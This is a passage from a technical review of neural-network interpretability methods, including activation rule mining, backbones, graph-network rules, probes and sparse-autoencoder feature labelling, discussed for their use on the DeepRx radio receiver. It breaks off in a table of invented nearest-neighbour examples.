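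No program can try every set of rules, so ExplaiNN starts with rules that predict a single unit and merges those with similar conditions, continuing as long as the description gets shorter. Fischer and colleagues tested it on artificial tables with 10,000 rows, containing between 10 and 500 planted rules. It recovered most of the planted rules and found few false ones. It still did well when noise had changed a tenth of the entries, even though the tables then contained more noise than signal.

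They then applied it to VGG-S, an image classifier, starting with rules between the class labels and the last hidden layer and working back towards the input. One rule connected seven breeds of small dog with five units. A picture generated to activate all five units showed the typical face of these breeds, but pictures generated for the single units were hard to interpret. Another chain of rules suggested that the network had learned to recognise some breeds from the side, because most of their training photographs were taken that way.

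A rule that contains a class label has some meaning even without generated pictures, which would not help with radio samples. For example, a developer would know that five units are active for seven breeds of dog even if the photographs were unreadable. DeepRx has no class labels, because its correct answers are random bits. But ExplaiNN accepts any table of on/off items, so a developer could add descriptors such as "SNR below 0 dB" or "pilots in two time steps" as extra columns. A rule could then link a set of units to a condition that engineers understand.

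This would also follow up a suggestion by Tuononen and colleagues, who found no sign of delay spread in single layers and propose looking for it across several successive layers. But the number of rules could be a problem. Fischer and colleagues obtained between a few hundred and 3,000 per run, and a developer would need descriptors just to decide which to read.

### Backbones for a group of inputs

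A developer may want to study only one group of inputs, such as those a network gets wrong. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that infers on/off rules for each predicted label, or for correct and incorrect classifications. In *Identification and Uses of Deep Learning Backbones via Pattern Mining*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) look for a "backbone", a small connected set of units that most inputs in a group activate. A backbone must include at least one unit from every hidden layer and overlap as little as possible with the backbones of other groups.

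They define "on" differently from Fischer and colleagues. They count only a fixed number of the most influential units as on, where a unit's influence is the size of its activation multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. This accounts for the fact that later layers can amplify a small output. But every input then has the same number of units on, so a weak response from the whole network can look the same as a strong one.

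The simplest ways to find a backbone are to take the units that are on for every input or the units that are on for at least one. Both fail in an example from Livanos and Davidson with eight units and five inputs, where four units are each on for four of the inputs and the other four are each on for only one. The first method selects no units, and the second selects all eight.

Their algorithm therefore starts by looking for a set of units shared by all inputs, then lowers the required number of inputs by one at a time until it finds a connected set that reaches every layer. It then adds the next most frequent sets as long as they improve its predictions of which units an input will activate. In a fully connected network, requiring sets to be connected excludes few of them, because almost any two units in neighbouring layers have a nonzero weight between them.

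Livanos and Davidson chose two kinds of data for which they thought input-based explanations might be useless. One network detects birdsong in spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a recording over time. The other identifies twelve people from embeddings, lists of abstract numbers that another network has computed from photographs of their faces. To test the backbones, they predicted each input's class from the backbone its activations resembled most. They also made separate backbones for correct and incorrect predictions, and flagged a prediction as a likely mistake if its activations resembled the backbones for incorrect predictions.

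| Result | Birdsong | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered by the backbones | Nearly 100% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy of the network | 85.2% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the backbones alone | 78.5% | 45% |
| Mistakes flagged | Nearly two-thirds | 21.4% |
| Correct predictions flagged | 5% | 12.1% |

For birdsong, switching the flagged answers raised accuracy from 85.2% to 91.3%. The face network makes many more mistakes, but its flags are less useful. Out of 1,000 predictions, about 86 flags would be right and 73 wrong, and switching the flagged answers would lower accuracy. Livanos and Davidson suspect that this is partly due to the small data set, which has only 53 photographs of some people.

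The birdsong result shows that a set of units can be useful before anybody has described it. But when a recording activates the "mistake" backbone, a developer still doesn't know whether the cause is wind, distance or a faulty microphone. The researchers visualised backbones only for handwritten digits, by searching for pictures that activate them. For other data, a developer could compare the descriptors of the flagged inputs with those of the rest. In DeepRx, inputs with many bit errors despite a high SNR would be a useful group to start with, because noise can't easily explain the errors.

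### Graph networks, where structure supplies the meaning

Graph neural networks take in nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer calculates a new list of numbers for every node from the node's own numbers and those of its neighbours. After three layers, a node's numbers can depend on everything within three steps of it.

*On GNN explanability with activation rules* presents INSIDE-GNN, a method for networks that sort graphs into two classes. It builds a table with one row per node and one column per unit, marking a unit as on for a node if its activation is positive. A rule pairs a set of units with a class. A graph supports the rule if the network assigns it to that class and at least one of its nodes has all those units on.

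To choose among the rules, the method estimates how likely each unit is to be on for each node, given how often the unit is on overall and how many units are on for that node. A rule is informative if it covers combinations that this estimate makes unlikely. Its interest is

interest = information in bits / (0.6 × number of units + 1)

In the paper's small example, a rule with two units covers two nodes in one graph and one node in another. Only the most informative node in each graph counts, and the estimated probabilities are 0.72 and 0.34 for the first graph and 0.99 and 0.47 for the second. The information is −log₂(0.72 × 0.34 × 0.99 × 0.47) = 3.13 bits, and the interest score is 3.13/2.2 = 1.4. The method subtracts the rule's interest score for the other class, which favours rules specific to one class. After selecting a rule, it sets the probabilities of the entries the rule covers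 to 1, so those entries add no information to later rules that cover them.

The researchers applied this to six collections of graphs, five of them real molecules, and kept at most ten rules per layer and class. They then gave a decision tree only the number of nodes in each graph that supported each rule. The tree reproduced between 86% and 98% of the network's decisions, so the rules retain most of the information the decisions depend on. But the rules are still lists of units, with no description of what those units represent. Mining the rules took from three minutes to about 59 hours.

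The next step is to interpret the rules. For every node, software computes the degree (the number of neighbours), the number of triangles that contain the node, the clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined to each other), and betweenness centrality (the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it). It also computes sums and averages over the node and its neighbours. Subgroup discovery, as used for groups of inputs, then searches for conditions that separate the nodes supporting a rule from the others.

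The clearest results come from artificial graphs in which the researchers hid either a five-node ring or a "house" (a square with a triangle on top).

| Layer | Class | Description of the supporting nodes | Weighted relative accuracy (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ring | Three neighbours | 0.248 |
| 2 | House | Two neighbours, no triangles nearby | 0.207 |
| 3 | House | Two neighbours that are not joined, in no triangle, but next to a node in one | 0.240 |

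The last description fits a bottom corner of the house almost perfectly. Nobody had to look at a graph to find it, and it doesn't depend on what the nodes represent. The other two descriptions show a limitation. The method found a rule associated with one class but described a general property, since many nodes outside the hidden shapes also have two or three neighbours.

A descriptor with a clear definition can also produce an obscure description. One rule for the ring requires a betweenness centrality of exactly 0.07608695652173914. This equals 21/276, the value for a ring node next to the point where the ring joins the rest of a 25-node graph. "Next to the attachment point" would be a much more helpful description, and it wouldn't depend on the size of the graph.

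For molecules, the researchers described each rule by the small fragments that its supporting nodes have in common. In a network that predicts whether a substance causes mutations, some fragments belong to chemical groups already known to be toxic, such as aromatic nitro groups. Interpreting these fragments depends on knowing which atoms are nitrogen and which are oxygen. If the atom types had been anonymised, a chemist might still have recognised a ring but not a nitro group.

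Radio samples have a structure too, since each of DeepRx's 2,688 grid positions has a known time step, subcarrier and distance to the nearest pilot. A developer could treat positions as INSIDE-GNN treats nodes, with one row of 64 on/off values per position, and then describe the positions that support each rule. If a set of units were on mainly at data positions far from any pilot, they might help interpolate the radio channel. Using one row per position would recover some of the information about position that averaging a feature map removes. However, 40,000 inputs would give over 107 million rows, so the developer would have to work with a sample.

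### Ranking a receiver's units by what they reveal about SNR

Tuononen and colleagues' probes for DeepRx can also be used to rank units. For each unit, they trained a separate network to predict the SNR from that unit's feature map alone. A lower squared error means the unit reveals more about the SNR. In B1-PRE, they repeated this on ten divisions of the data and with ten random starting points, and the results were reasonably consistent. On individual inputs, the errors for unit 57, which ranked at the bottom with unit 46, were about ten times those for the more informative unit 20.

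A ranking does not show whether the last unit contains any information about the SNR. A developer can check by comparing its probe's error with the error from always guessing the average SNR. For SNR values spread evenly from −10 to 25 dB, that guess has a mean squared error of 35²/12, or about 102. If the probe does no better, the unit contains nothing that the probe can use to predict the SNR.

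The ranking also considers units one at a time, which can be misleading. Suppose unit A outputs the sum of an input's SNR and some unrelated quantity, and unit B outputs only the unrelated quantity. A probe on A makes large errors and a probe on B fails, but subtracting B from A gives the SNR exactly. B would come last in the ranking even though a later layer may need it to recover the SNR. The top ten units may also all carry the same information, making nine of them redundant. The method also works on sets of units, but B1-PRE has 2,016 pairs, and each would need its own probe.

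In the replication for delay spread, Tuononen and colleagues ranked both whole layers and the single units of B1-PRE. No unit stood out, because the probes did poorly on all of them. For user speed, they tested only two whole layers, so they could have missed a single unit that responds to speed.

The limited bandwidth, which they estimate causes an uncertainty of about 50 nanoseconds, can't fully explain the failure on delay spread. Delay spreads in the data have a standard deviation of 84 nanoseconds, so a probe with a typical error of 50 would still do far better than guessing the average. Either the samples contain less information than this estimate implies, DeepRx discards some of it, or the probes fail to find it. Training the same probe on the raw samples would help distinguish these possibilities.

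### NeurFlow, and the steps that need pictures

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) group the units of image classifiers and connect the groups across layers. They describe their method as the first to use groups of neurons as the basic elements of an explanation, although Fischer and colleagues had traced groups through several layers four years earlier. NeurFlow adds a measure of how strongly each group contributes to the next.

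Cao and colleagues start with the image patches that activate a unit most strongly, which they treat as the unit's "concept". They then find the units in the previous layer that matter most for this concept. Suppose a unit has 50 top patches. An earlier unit is important if removing it leaves only 10 of those patches in the top 50, but not if 45 remain. Testing every combination of units would take too long, so they estimate importance from gradients. They report that these estimates correlate strongly with the effect of removal.

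| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cut the images of one class into patches of different sizes | A network with classes, and inputs that still make sense in pieces |
| Find the patches that activate a unit most | Activations |
| Find the most important units in the previous layer | Activations and gradients |
| Divide a unit's patches into groups with similar activations | Activations |
| Group units whose patches produce similar activations | Activations |
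| Recognise what the patches in a group show | Somebody who can read the pictures |

Most of this is arithmetic that would work for any data. Cutting up the input is harder with a radio receiver, because a piece of the grid without pilots lacks information that DeepRx needs to decode it, but a developer could use whole inputs instead. In the last step, a comparison of descriptors would have to replace the viewer.

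Even then, a unit's strongest responses may be misleading. If its activation falls steadily as the SNR rises, the 50 inputs that activate it most will all be very noisy. The unit would then look like a detector of bad signals, although it responds to the whole range of SNRs.

### Does the set of units affect the output?

Most of these methods look for units that are active together, but such units do not necessarily influence what the network does. For some of the methods, but not all, researchers then changed something and observed the output.

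| Method | What the search finds | Test of an effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| ExplaiNN | Units that are on together | Cutting the weights from the units to a class |
| Backbones | Influential units that a group shares | None; the researchers used them to predict mistakes |
| INSIDE-GNN | Units that are on together for a class | Removing parts of the graph, not units |
| Ranking by SNR | Units from which a probe can predict SNR | None |
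| NeurFlow | Units that affect a unit in the next layer | Masking units linked to suspected biases |

Fischer and colleagues took every unit that a rule connected to a class and set its weight to that class to zero. The network's accuracy on the class dropped to zero in most cases, and far more than when they removed the same number of random weights. The network then often chose a similar class, such as "dumbbell" for a barbell. This is good evidence that the units matter, but random weights are an easy comparison. Units that are on whenever a class appears tend to have large weights to it, so removing the largest weights might have done as much damage. The test also removed the weights for all of a class's rules at once, so it doesn't show that any particular set of units works as a group.

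The INSIDE-GNN study removed the part of each graph that a rule marked and counted how often the network's decision changed. With five edges marked per graph, the decision changed for 63% of the molecules in the mutation data, compared with 31% for the best of three competing methods, which were also limited to five edges. However, the study tried several rules for each graph and kept the one that changed the output most, so the comparison favours its method.

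In the artificial graphs, the simplest version removed almost everything, which changed the network's decision for every house but for no ring. The network probably assigns any almost empty graph to the ring class, regardless of what the rule pointed to. All these tests change the input, so they show that a part of the graph matters, but not that the units in the rule are responsible.

*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) tests its selection of units directly by removing the rest. It chooses which units to keep from activation statistics alone, with no knowledge of the task, and then checks how well the reduced network performs. The selection worked in a broad range of cases, especially when only a few units remained. The choice of units mattered less when almost all of them remained. The study did not compare its selection with methods that use weights or gradients, so it doesn't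 show that activations are the best guide to which units to keep.

For DeepRx, the obvious candidates are units 46 and 57. A developer could fix both at their average activation and measure the bit error rate at several SNRs, then do the same with randomly chosen pairs. If the error rate hardly changed for 46 and 57 but rose for most other pairs, the ranking would have identified units that the receiver can do without. If it rose as much for 46 and 57 as for the other pairs, the two units probably do something useful that a probe for SNR can't detect.

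## Sparse features and the labels given to them

Several units together can carry a meaning that none of them has alone, and one unit can take part in several unrelated meanings. A developer who looks up the descriptors of the inputs that activate such a unit most will get a blend that describes none of those inputs well. Sparse autoencoders try to split the activations into features with one meaning each. Somebody still has to work out what each feature means, which is difficult when nobody can interpret the examples.

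### Why one unit responds to several things

The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) summarises it, a network can represent more concepts than a layer has units, so the concepts have to share units. For example, a layer with two units might represent three concepts.

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
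|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Unit 2 responds strongly to both B and C, so a list of its strongest inputs mixes the two. But each concept produces its own combination of activations, so a later layer can distinguish the concepts. To detect A, that layer can subtract 0.75 times unit 2's activation from unit 1's and replace any negative result with zero. This gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

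If A and B occur together, both units output 1, and the same calculation gives only 0.25. Sharing units therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that developers train on the recorded activations of a finished network. It usually has more features than the layer has units. An encoder turns the activations *x* into features *z*, and a decoder turns the features back into an approximation x̂ of the activations:

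z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training sets the weights *W* and the constants *b*. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, meaning the combination of units that the feature stands for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the classic loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. The second is λ times the sum of all the feature strengths, so it penalises explanations that use many features. Without this term, an SAE with more features than units could copy the activations without separating anything. If λ is too large, the SAE uses fewer features but discards information.

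In the example above, an SAE might have one feature for each concept. It can reconstruct the activations 0.6 and 0.8 exactly from either C at strength 1 or A at 0.6 and B at 0.8. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.10 for C alone and 0.14 for A and B together. Training therefore favours C.

The penalty makes the SAE slightly underestimate the concept's strength, because the loss for C, (1 − z)² + 0.1z, is smallest at z = 0.95 rather than z = 1. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. With either method, a developer chooses how sparse the features should be.

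Sparse features may not suit a radio receiver. A photograph contains only a few of thousands of possible objects, but every radio input has an SNR, a delay spread and a user speed. An SAE trained on DeepRx's layer B1-PRE might represent SNR with one feature that grows steadily as SNR rises, or divide the range into overlapping bands with a feature for each. The bands would look like separate concepts, just as clusters can, even though the layer responded to one continuous quantity.

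### Rules over table columns

With text, researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. With a table, software can instead search for rules that describe the inputs that activate the feature, as it can for any group of inputs. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) use this approach in *XNNTAB*. They train an ordinary network on a table, then train an SAE on its last hidden layer. Next, they retrain the output weights to work with the SAE's reconstruction and merge them with the decoder. Each class score is then a weighted sum of the SAE's features, so a developer can see exactly how much each feature contributes.

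A program called Skope-rules generates rules to describe the training rows that strongly activate each feature. It accepts a rule only if every training row that satisfies the rule strongly activates the feature, but the rule may cover as little as a fifth of the rows that do. The table shows some results for Adult, a set of census records from which the network predicts income.

| Feature | Strongly activating rows | Rule | Share covered |
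|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15,294 | Not married, education level below 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 76% |
| 9 | 11,968 | Not married, aged 37 or under, education level below 12 | 61% |
| 8 | 11,634 | Not married, aged 34 or under, education level below 12 | 56% |
| 63 | 978 | Female, aged 18 or under, works at most 24 hours a week | 24% |
| 3 | 212 | Capital gain above 34,569 | 72% |

The rules are short, averaging 2.4 conditions across seven data sets, and making the network interpretable reduced its accuracy only slightly. On the Adult data set, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally) was 0.795, compared with 0.796 for the ordinary network. On a forest-cover data set, it scored 0.878, well above logistic regression (0.476) but below XGBoost (0.942), a method based on many decision trees.

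Elhadri and colleagues call the network fully interpretable, which is too strong. The rule for feature 63 leaves out three-quarters of the rows that strongly activate the feature, and those rows may have something else in common. The network also uses some features that have no rule. A decision about spam involves 3.3 active features on average, but one about forest cover involves 115, which is more rules than most people would read.

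The definition of "strongly" also favours the method, because the researchers tried five cut-offs and chose the one that produced rules for the most features. The class scores also depend on weak activations, which the rules do not describe.

The meaning in these labels comes entirely from the column names. One rule for spam requires high values of "char_freq_21" and "char_freq_24" and a long run of capital letters. The numbers 21 and 24 are hexadecimal codes for the exclamation mark and the dollar sign. Readers who don't know this can't recognise the rule as describing a typical advertisement, and are in the same position as someone reading an anonymised table. For DeepRx, a developer could run the same search over the recorded simulator settings.

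### Labelled examples of a concept

A sensor series has no columns that a rule could use, but people can often point to examples of a concept. For example, an expert can mark where a long jumper takes off in a sports recording. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot et al., 2026) uses such examples to label features after training.

Their SAE differs from the others in this section because it takes in the series itself, not a layer's activations. It needs only the outputs of the network it explains, so it can't show what any particular layer has learned. To tie the features to the network *f*, they add a term to the loss:

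‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖²

Here x̃ is the series that the SAE reconstructs from its features. The term penalises reconstructions that change the network's prediction. A second term decodes new combinations of features into a series and tests whether encoding that series recovers the same features. A third compares the network's outputs after changes to the features, to encourage the same kind of change to have similar effects on different series.

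To label the features, a developer collects one set of series that contain a concept and a second set chosen at random from the rest. A support vector machine, a type of classifier, then learns to tell the two sets apart by their feature activations. Its boundary can be curved, which matters if a concept activates either of two features but never both. The label therefore applies to a region of feature values and may involve several features.

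Like other probes, this classifier can find only concepts that someone chose in advance. For DeepRx, a developer could simulate as many examples of each concept as needed.

The evidence for the features is better than the evidence for any one label. Oublal and colleagues switched off the features that seemed relevant to a prediction and measured the squared change in the network's output. Their method caused the largest change on three of five data sets and the second largest on the other two, slightly behind a method called CounTS. In an experiment on artificial series, removing the term that preserves predictions reduced the change from 2.12 to 1.31. However, the full method's scores in that experiment are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for an energy data set, so one set may be mislabelled. A large change shows that the removed features matter to the prediction, but not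 that "take-off" is the right name for them.

### Descriptions from a language model

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) asked a language model to name features of Boltz-1, an open network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 types. For each residue, the layer they studied outputs 384 activations. The SAE converts these into 2,048 features and keeps the 256 strongest. That is an eighth of the features but two-thirds of the original number of values, so the description is not very sparse.

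The standard way to score a label is to describe the feature and then simulate it. One language model writes a description based on the feature's strongest examples. A second model, given only that description, predicts where the feature will be active, and the score measures how well the predictions match its actual activity. Jedryszek and Crook object that this confuses whether the feature has a clear meaning with whether the model is good at describing it. A plausible description can also be false, for example if it mentions only the end of the protein chain but the feature also fires at the start.

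The score also depends heavily on the test inputs. The researchers calculated how well the description "active on every residue of type X" would predict the activation of features that respond to X only in certain surroundings. On random stretches of protein, the median correlation was 0.08. When half the stretches were the ones that activated the feature most, it rose to 0.47, although the description still left out the surroundings.

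Their own pipeline therefore separates the decisions. Before paying for any language model, they rank the features by stability, which they measure by retraining the SAE from other random starting values and checking whether each feature's direction reappears. They then run an intruder test, which needs no description of the feature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sees five stretches of protein with certain residues marked. The marked residues activate the feature in four of them, and the model has to identify the fifth. A feature passes if the model is right at least 50% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a separate request, the same model then writes a one-sentence label from the feature's examples and nearby database notes.

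The intruder test nearly failed because the model's output limit was too low. When the model could write only 16 tokens (pieces of words), it scored 17% on 20 features that each detect one amino acid. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without these easy cases, the researchers could have concluded that the features had no meaning.

Of 141 features, 17 passed. Nine of these were among the 17 most stable features, so ranking by stability saved money. An even simpler measure did better. For each feature, the researchers calculated what share of the residues activating it were of the most common type. A cut-off of 50% selected 25 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed. The researchers thought of this measure after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on other features.

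The success of such a simple measure points to a weakness in the intruder test. A rule based only on the types of the marked residues was right in 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for the language model. When the most common marked residue was the same type in the intruder as in the other stretches, the model's accuracy fell to 15.3%, no better than guessing. The model seems to have identified intruders by their marked amino acids rather than by the surrounding sequence.

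### What a label must predict

The last step turns each label into a testable prediction. Before calculating anything, Jedryszek and Crook wrote down which type of residue the label named and which database category its surroundings implied. If a feature responds to residues that bind zinc, it should fire on annotated zinc-binding sites more often than expected by chance.

Zinc usually binds to histidine and cysteine, so any feature that detected these two amino acids would seem to detect zinc when compared with all residues. The researchers therefore compared the residues that activate a feature with others of the same types. For one feature, 70% of the activating residues were annotated zinc sites, 13 times the rate among all histidines and cysteines (about 5%).

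| Label | Share in the named surroundings | Compared with the same residue type | 95% interval | Label holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histidine or cysteine that binds zinc | 70% | 13.0 times | 9.2–18.1 | Yes |
| Histidine in the sequence His-Arg-Asp | 53% | 114 times | 68–178 | Yes |
| Glycine in loops | 68% | 1.13 times | 1.07–1.19 | Yes |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 29% | 0.94 times | 0.92–0.95 | No |
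| Tyrosine at the edge of a disordered region | 2% | 1.29 times | 0.27–2.76 | No |

Every label named the residue correctly, which is unsurprising because the residues were marked in the language model's input. The labels' claims about the residue's surroundings held in 11 of the 16 cases the researchers could test. They held for nine of the ten features that respond to a residue only in special surroundings, but for only two of the six that respond to it more generally. The proline feature fires on 86.5% of all prolines, so "proline" alone would have been a better label than one that also mentions boundaries.

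A label can hold and still be uninformative, as in the glycine example. Some failures may be due to too little data, since the tyrosine result is based on four residues. The language model had also seen some of the database notes that the researchers later used to check the labels, but the same labels held and failed when they removed the proteins it had seen.

The features with the most specific labels had low stability. Four zinc features and the His-Arg-Asp feature scored between 0.21 and 0.41, on a scale where 1 means that the other SAEs found the same direction. A strict stability filter would have discarded all five. Their low scores also mean that another SAE trained on the same layer might not contain them. The evidence links these features to real biology, but nobody has tested whether Boltz-1 uses them to make its predictions.

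The approach carries over to radio data because the language model worked from descriptors, such as residue types, protein names and database notes, and did not interpret Boltz-1's activations. For DeepRx, a developer could give it the simulator settings of the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. If the resulting label were "noisy signals with a long delay spread", its second half would predict that inputs that strongly activate the feature have longer delay spreads than other equally noisy inputs.

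| | XNNTab | TimeSAE | Boltz-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the words | Column names | Concepts that people have labelled | Database notes and what the language model knows |
| What receives the label | One feature | A region of the feature values | One feature |
| Concepts it can name | Combinations of columns | Only those with examples | Any, but developers can check only recorded ones |
| Needed for DeepRx | Simulator settings | Simulated examples of each condition | Simulator settings and a model that knows radio terms |

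With hundreds or thousands of features, some labels will fit by chance, a problem that a later section takes up.

### Discovering concepts that nobody listed

An SAE may be the wrong tool if a developer already knows which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations of SAEs for language models. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the original activations. In the other, Wu and colleagues found that simple prompting was better than an SAE at making a model write about a given concept. After results like these, a team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority.

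Peng and colleagues argue that these results concern only known concepts, which the researcher specifies at the start. An SAE calculates its features from the activations, so it can't contain more information about a known concept than they do. Its advantage is producing a list of candidates. A researcher who asks what makes people click on a headline can check which features predict clicks and may find that a feature for surprise does. Surprise is a familiar concept, but the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the answer. Peng and colleagues also accept that SAEs are improving at tasks with known concepts, so the division is not absolute.

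By this argument, a developer who wants to know whether DeepRx represents SNR should train a probe, and an SAE would be more useful for finding what is missing from the list of descriptors. But the argument relies on examples that a person can read, such as headlines that make them think of surprise. DeepRx's inputs can't be read this way, so the developer could compare a feature's inputs only with the recorded descriptors, which are concepts they already know. The SAE still provides a specific set of inputs that share something the list may not explain, and the developer can then compute new descriptors for those inputs.

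Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the first part of this process, which is finding and ranking candidates. They trained SAEs on the activations of DINOv3, a general image network, without using labels, and checked whether the features matched concepts that people had already named.

On ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled objects, a basic SAE covered 26% of the classes, meaning that at least one feature was a reasonable detector for each of them. The best version covered 58%, while principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data, covered 8%. The comparison favours the SAE somewhat, since it had 16,384 features that could match a class and PCA had 256 components. But k-means also had 16,384 clusters and covered only 3%. On photographs of fish, the SAE covered seven of ten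 body parts, and it detected common parts better than rare ones. For a receiver, this suggests that an SAE could easily miss an unusual radio condition.

The third experiment comes closest to scientific work. Some butterflies of the species *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* look almost identical, and biologists tell them apart by small details of the wings. The researchers ranked every feature by how well it separated the two:

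selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|

Here *P* is the probability that a random image of one species activates the feature more than a random image of the other. If *P* is 0.95, the selectivity is 0.9. For each of the three pairs of lookalikes, the top feature and at least three of the top five matched wing details that biologists already used. One of the images that activated a feature most strongly turned out to have the wrong species label.

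This result is a rediscovery, and Beattie and colleagues claim no new biological finding. An expert on the team judged the features by looking at wings, so the experiment does not test whether features can be named without examples that people can interpret. The ranking does not require pictures, though, so a developer could rank DeepRx's features by how well they separate inputs with many bit errors from equally noisy inputs with few, and then look for descriptors of only the top ones.

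### Features that miss similar inputs

A feature's strongest examples don't show which similar texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 texts that activate the feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. This method doesn't use labels, so a bad label can't affect the result.

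Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to half or fewer of the similar texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. People checked whether the texts were similar without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

The 82 features are only 6% of the total, so most features in the study are fairly reliable. But the study excluded rare features and those that depend on long passages, and these may be less reliable. Average sensitivity also fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can replace a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra if another feature covers algebra.

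The Boltz-1 features have similar gaps. The His-Arg-Asp feature fires on nine of the 23 places where that sequence occurs. According to the published figures, the zinc feature in the table above fires on about a quarter of the annotated zinc sites. "Fires on zinc sites" fairly describes what activates it, but a developer who used it as a zinc detector would miss most of the sites.

A simulator would make this test easier for radio data than for text. The developer could take an input that activates a feature and generate copies with the same SNR, delay spread, speed and simulated radio channel, but with new bits and noise. If the feature did not activate on most of the copies, it would depend on something other than those settings, perhaps on the random bits.

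### Mixtures and duplicates

SAE features can also be less separate than they look. Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 SAEs for language models, especially their dominant features, which account for the largest share of the total activation. A language model described each feature, and a judge model used the description to rank three texts by how strongly they would activate it. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. The judge ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of the features and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

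This gap of 2.3 percentage points is small and was not statistically significant for two of the seven types of SAE. Its direction is unwelcome, though, because a developer relies most on the dominant features. The researchers found the same tendency in artificial data with known concepts, where no language model had to judge.

Duplicate features are a clearer problem. Two features are redundant if their decoder directions are nearly the same, since they then add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction. At the researchers' threshold, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per feature as the average active feature. In one example, a feature fired 316 times on the word "the" and another fired 57 times on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only seven times, so their strongest examples suggest two separate concepts. Yet adding either feature's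 direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word, by 0.56 for the first and 0.61 for the second.

Features 8 and 9 in the census table may be another case, since every person who satisfies the rule for feature 8 also satisfies the rule for feature 9. Elhadri and colleagues suggest removing or combining such features. Developers can look for duplicates in any kind of data, because comparing decoder directions requires only arithmetic. For DeepRx, they should do this before they count the features that respond to SNR and conclude that the layer contains that many concepts.

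### No name yet, or no single meaning

When no label fits a feature, either we lack the right descriptor and need new measurements, or the feature mixes unrelated things and we need a different sparse autoencoder (SAE). We can't tell which from the failed label alone. For example, the label "proline at structural boundaries" was wrong, even though the feature has a clear meaning.

A feature can also fail the intruder test and still have an accurate label. One of the four zinc features scored 42%, below the pass mark, but its label matched the database when the researchers checked it. People can't take the test with radio samples, and a language model could compare only the descriptors.

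Developers can check whether a feature mixes conditions by looking at the descriptors of its strongest inputs. If these inputs have SNRs around −8 dB and 20 dB with almost none in between, the feature may combine two conditions. A wider SAE might split it into two features, each active in one range, which would support that reading. If the strongest inputs show no pattern in any descriptor but the feature responds reliably to new copies of them, it is a good candidate for a missing name, and the developer should record it the same way as an unexplained group.

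A feature can also seem to respond to unrelated things because the list of descriptors lacks the property they share. Of the residues that activate the strongest zinc feature, 58% are histidines and the rest are cysteines. If a developer could describe residues only by amino acid type, this feature would seem to respond to two unrelated things. Once the list includes zinc binding, one description covers most of these residues.

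## Explaining a single input

When a receiver gets one transmission badly wrong, a developer wants to know what the network did with that input. Software can mark the pixels that mattered in a photograph, but people can't interpret radio samples even when the important ones are marked. Four other methods explain an input through similar inputs, cluster numbers, training examples or named parts, so nobody has to recognise the input itself.

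| Method | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Which known inputs produce similar activations in this layer? | Storing the activations of every known input |
| Cluster path | Which route does the input take through the layers, and how common is it? | Clustering several layers once |
| Influence functions | Which training examples raised or lowered the error on this input? | Work equal to several passes over the training data |
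| Removal | Which parts of the input does the decision depend on? | Hundreds or thousands of runs of the network per input |

### Neighbours in a layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) compares an input with the training examples closest to it in each layer. If most of these neighbours have the label the network predicts, the training data support the prediction. This check would fail with DeepRx because its labels are random bits, and any two inputs agree on about half of them by chance. A developer can look up the neighbours' descriptors and error rates instead.

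Suppose an engineer records a signal over the air and knows nothing about the conditions. She finds the five simulated inputs closest to it in one layer (the numbers are invented).

| Neighbour | SNR | Delay spread | User speed | Bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 dB | 270 ns | 4 m/s | 3.1% |
| 2 | 13 dB | 290 ns | 31 m/s | 2.6% |
| 3 | 12 dB | 255 ns | 18 m/s | 2.9% |
| 4 | 10 dB | 285 ns | 9 m/s | 3.8% |
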